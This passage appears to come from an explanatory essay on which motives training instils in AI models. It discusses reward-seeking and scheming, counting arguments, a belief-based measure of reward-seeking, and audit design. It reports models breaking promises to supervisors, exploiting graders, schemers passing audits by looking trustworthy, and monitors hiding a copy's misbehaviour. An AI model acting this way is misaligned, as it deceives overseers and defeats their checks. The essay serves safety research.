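After release, the families can differ greatly, which Mallen later clarified is the main reason to distinguish them. In his example, a model that cheats on its tasks because it wants reward may invent new ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while one that cheats out of a few narrow habits is less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misbehavior of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

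### What breaks a tie

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for everything apart from rewarded behavior that affects which motive wins. They compare the whole process to Bayesian inference, in which a prior probability and new evidence together determine the final probability. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has this form, if we treat each motive as a single answer:

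odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose the starting model favors the intended motive over reward-seeking by 1,000 to 1, and reward-seeking earns 3 points more, as in the table. With β = 1, the intended motive is still ahead by about 50 to 1. With β = 0.3, reward-seeking is ahead by about 22 to 1. Reward-seeking and scheming earn the same reward, so the formula doesn't change the odds between them, although those odds can drift in real training.

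The priors that Mallen and Shlegeris discuss favor different families:

- Pretraining and documents about the model's intended character may favor the motive developers want. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some profitable ways to cheat because they never tried them. This advantage should shrink as reinforcement learning increases.
- Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, since a single goal that covers every situation could take fewer parameters than many drives.
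- Speed favors narrow drives, which need little reasoning. It also favors fitness-seekers over schemers, which have to work out that reward serves a later goal.
- Disuse may turn schemers into reward-seekers. A schemer needs some way to recognize when it should stop pursuing reward, but if that never happens in training, the ability may waste away.

Nobody has measured how strong these priors are in a large model, so we can't yet use the theory to rank the three families. Some of these priors can also become part of the reward. If developers penalize long reasoning and a schemer's extra reasoning lowers its reward by 0.01, it no longer ties with the other motives. With β = 0.001 in the formula, that difference would shift the odds against the schemer by a factor of about 22,000. A schemer that learned to do without the extra reasoning would avoid the penalty.

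Intended motives may also survive training without earning the maximum reward. Training rarely finds the highest-reward behavior, and a mostly well-meaning model could make up the missing reward through a few bad habits. Developers can help by correcting the reward or by changing the instructions to match it. The second approach is called inoculation prompting. If the prompt allows the model to exploit a faulty test, the model can do so while following instructions, so rewarding the exploit no longer works against the motive to follow instructions.

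The theory has important gaps. A model penalized early for a crude form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would earn reward, and Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their approach is of little use if many such accidents shape a model's motives. The theory also leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own goals, which Mallen later said might be the main cause of AI motives. Redwood Research expects that a model with mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones could come to favor the long-term ones after reflecting, because a goal such as maximizing the current reward gives the model little reason to preserve that goal for the future.

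### Does it matter how many goals would lead to scheming?

The best-known argument about which of several equally rewarded motives training selects is based on how many possible motives there are of each kind. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers models that understand their own training and pursue goals by making plans. To earn a high reward without scheming, such a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting reward or doing the task. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, because performing well in training might help it achieve that goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward, which might suggest that training will probably produce a schemer.

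Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this "strict" version, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual model. Suppose Bob is choosing a restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant anyway. If we don't know what he prefers, the ratio is some evidence that he'll choose a Chinese restaurant, but it doesn't justify odds of ten to one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously unless something in training works against it. Carlsmith's gut judgment is that a somewhat better-than-human model of this kind, trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks, has about a 25% chance of scheming.

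Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a large numerical advantage for schemer-like goals. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step halves the schemers' share relative to the rest, the two are equal after 100 steps. A very large training run may have more than a million steps, in which case an average shift in the odds of only 0.007% per step would be enough.

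If schemers and non-schemers behave identically and earn identical rewards, the reward can't shift training toward either one. Carlsmith's main candidate for what could is the extra reasoning that scheming requires, which puts schemers at a disadvantage. Developers might be able to increase that disadvantage by giving the model less time. Carlsmith expects it to outweigh any advantage schemers have from simpler goals, because every capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward in detail, so a simpler goal gives schemers little advantage.

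### Undetermined is not the same as random

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that reward determines motives even less than it determines actions, because many motives can lead to the same action. A more extreme view is that the goals of any sufficiently capable system will be random. On this view, such a system knows that training will change it if it performs badly, so it pursues the maximum reward whatever its ultimate goal is. Changing that goal would not change its reward, so the gradient with respect to the goal is zero, and training improves the system's abilities without affecting its goal.

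A zero gradient leaves a goal unchanged rather than making it random. Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing blue diamonds after training on red crosses, because nothing in the second stage lowered that value. If a model starts reinforcement learning with goals its developers chose, this gives some reason to expect those goals to survive.

Defenders of the extreme view can reply that training keeps changing the rest of the network. If it produces a better way to plan, it may replace the parts that stored the old goal, and the reward won't restore that goal. OpenAI's midtraining experiment is consistent with this, since reasoning training removed most of the differences between its models except on the questions closest to the documents. But the models that lost those differences became similar to one another on the distant tests. If their new goals were random, their results would have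 varied, although the experiment could easily have missed this with only one run per recipe.

### The case against counting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training examples perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, but the network learned to add.

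Ordinary training avoided bad solutions even though they were close to good ones. In another cited experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these had weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assign equal probability to every possibility just because we don't know which ones training favors. They also deny that a network stores its goal in a separate place. In their view, a goal is a summary of behavior, so counting goals in isolation makes no sense. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

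The best reply is to count settings of the network instead of functions. As commenters on the essay point out, a simple function can correspond to far more settings than a complicated one. Suppose a model is a 10-bit program. A rule that takes 3 bits to write leaves 7 bits free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs follow it. A rule that takes 8 bits leaves 2 bits free, so only 4 programs follow it. Counting programs therefore favors simple rules, which often generalize well, so the addition example no longer refutes the method.

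This repaired count can support either side. Suppose the goal of being helpful takes 8 bits to write, so 4 programs have it. If the strategy "do well in training, then pursue the goal written in the remaining bits" takes 5 bits, then 32 programs scheme, each for a different goal, and schemers outnumber helpful programs by 8 to 1. If the strategy takes 9 bits, only 2 programs scheme, and helpful programs outnumber schemers by 2 to 1. The answer for a real network depends on how hard the strategy is to represent compared with the intended goal, which nobody knows.

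Belrose and Pope think the evidence favors non-schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could misbehave without being caught. This is a reasonable argument against scheming in simple models. It is weaker for a model that already makes long-term plans and adapts them to small details, because such a model has overcome much of that tendency in order to do its job.

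Their evidence about generalization also comes mostly from new cases similar to the training data. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT generalized well to cases like that but differed widely in situations where two motives would lead to different behavior. This problem remains even if goals are defined as a summary of behavior, since two models can behave alike in training and differently afterwards.

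Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is poor evidence without a theory of what networks learn. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition, under which the more numerous outcome is likelier only if there is no strong reason to expect the other. But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%. That would take strong evidence about the tendencies of large networks, which Belrose and Pope's essay covers only briefly.

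### Measuring a motive by changing a belief

Changing a model's beliefs can reveal its motives. If a model does what it thinks the grader rewards, changing its belief about the grader should change its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor after release.

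Telling the model about the grader in a prompt is unreliable because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test. So the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if a false claim were true.

One false claim wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python. The model might then use them more because it wants to satisfy the grader, because it infers that users like them too, or because the documents mention them so often. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

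grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions) − rate(grader prefers loops),

where each rate is how often that copy uses comprehensions rather than loops. If the copies use them 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it gives them equal weight.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding style choices where the model had no obvious reason to prefer one option. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between two authorities that weren't graders, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero and changed less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient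 to every authority the documents described.

They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then discovers that it can't finish without it. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026), a longer account by the same team, gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
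|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Anyone who tested the checkpoints only with those documents would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

To validate the measure, the researchers tested it on two models whose tendencies they knew more about, because Redwood Research had independently trained them to exploit flaws in their rewards. On list comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the modified version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less.

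Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time, though less clearly for the version trained to please the user, where the gaps were smaller. The researchers attribute this to the original model, which already leaned toward the grader.

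These checks are good evidence that the measure responds to reward-seeking. However, it can't separate fitness-seekers, which value reward for its own sake, from schemers, which use it to gain power later, because both would give the same result. Late checkpoints may also absorb claims about graders more readily than claims about other authorities, which would increase the gap even if the motive stayed the same. The comparisons between other authorities don't rule this out. The team expects the method to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing false documents.

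Related evidence from another developer, Anthropic, is mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite its report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In a later system card, quoted in a reader's comment on the longer account, Anthropic reported that suppressing this awareness mostly changed habits of style and presentation, which suggests that a model can be aware of a grader without basing its decisions mainly on it.

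### Why one run can't show convergence

The checkpoints come from a single run, so they show how one model changed. If that model happened to start thinking about the grader early in training and earned reward by doing so, every later checkpoint could have inherited the habit. A model trained with another seed might have learned to do the tasks without it.

Suppose we count each training run as either clearly reward-seeking or not, and a share p of a recipe's runs are reward-seeking. If we observe one run and it is reward-seeking, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p below 5%. If we observed ten runs and all were reward-seeking, we could rule out values below about 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

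The repeated reinforcement learning runs proposed in the section on midtraining would give better evidence if researchers measured the grader gap in every final model. Starting the runs from several different checkpoints would show how much the results depend on the starting model. The grader gap doesn't distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers, so researchers would also need something like honest tests, along with tasks in which reward and long-term influence conflict.

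### What follows if the runs agree

If nearly all runs of a training recipe end with the same motive, developers who audit one run can learn a lot about the next. They could study that motive in detail and expect their findings to remain useful after retraining.

Developers would also be unable to avoid a bad motive by changing the seed. Every copy would have the same flaw, and so might models that other companies train with similar rewards. Using one run to check another would help less, just as ensembles of reward models failed to correct mistakes that all their members shared.

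Motives that earn the same reward can differ in how dangerous they are. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeker assigned to monitor another copy of itself would probably report misbehavior, since it would earn its own reward for doing so. But it would expect no reward for reporting misbehavior too subtle for developers to recognize. An influence-seeker might stay silent even about misbehavior developers could recognize, because reporting a copy of itself could lead them to withdraw the model.

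When several training runs produce the same motive, the remedy depends on the cause. If a flawed reward pushes every run toward reward-seeking, developers have to correct the reward or weaken the optimization. If the motive is the same because the runs share a starting model, changing that model could shift the motive in all of them.

### What follows if they don't

If training runs with equal rewards produce models with different motives, developers learn little about one model by auditing another. They could train several models, audit each and keep the best, but how well this works depends on what the audits miss.

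Suppose an audit passes 95% of models with the intended motive, 10% of reward-seekers and 90% of schemers, which know how to look trustworthy. The table compares two hypothetical recipes, with 100 runs each:

| Motive | Recipe A: trained | Recipe A: pass | Recipe B: trained | Recipe B: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward-seeking | 30 | 3 | 90 | 9 |
| Scheming | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

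The audit raises the share of models with the intended motive from 60% to 83% under recipe A, but it raises the share of schemers from 10% to 50% under recipe B. Retraining until a model passes is therefore much riskier when the recipe rarely produces the intended motive, and the final audit result looks the same either way. Redwood Research warns of a similar process in which developers repeatedly remove the misaligned motives they can see and end up with hidden ones.

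When several motives earn the same reward, developers can try to influence which one the model learns without giving up any reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests doing this during reinforcement learning, for example by using prompts that affect how the model understands its own actions, or by discarding attempts whose reasoning shows a bad motive. Training should work against this less than it would against blocking rewarded actions. The essay acknowledges that existing evidence doesn't separate the effect of motives from that of actions. The model might also learn to state more appealing motives while still acting on others.

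Training runs could also produce models that are alike in one respect and different in another. For example, two schemers might behave identically in training and both seek power after release, one to make paperclips and the other to protect animals. An audit that exposed the first would give good reason to expect the second to seek power too, but it wouldn't reveal what the second would use that power for.
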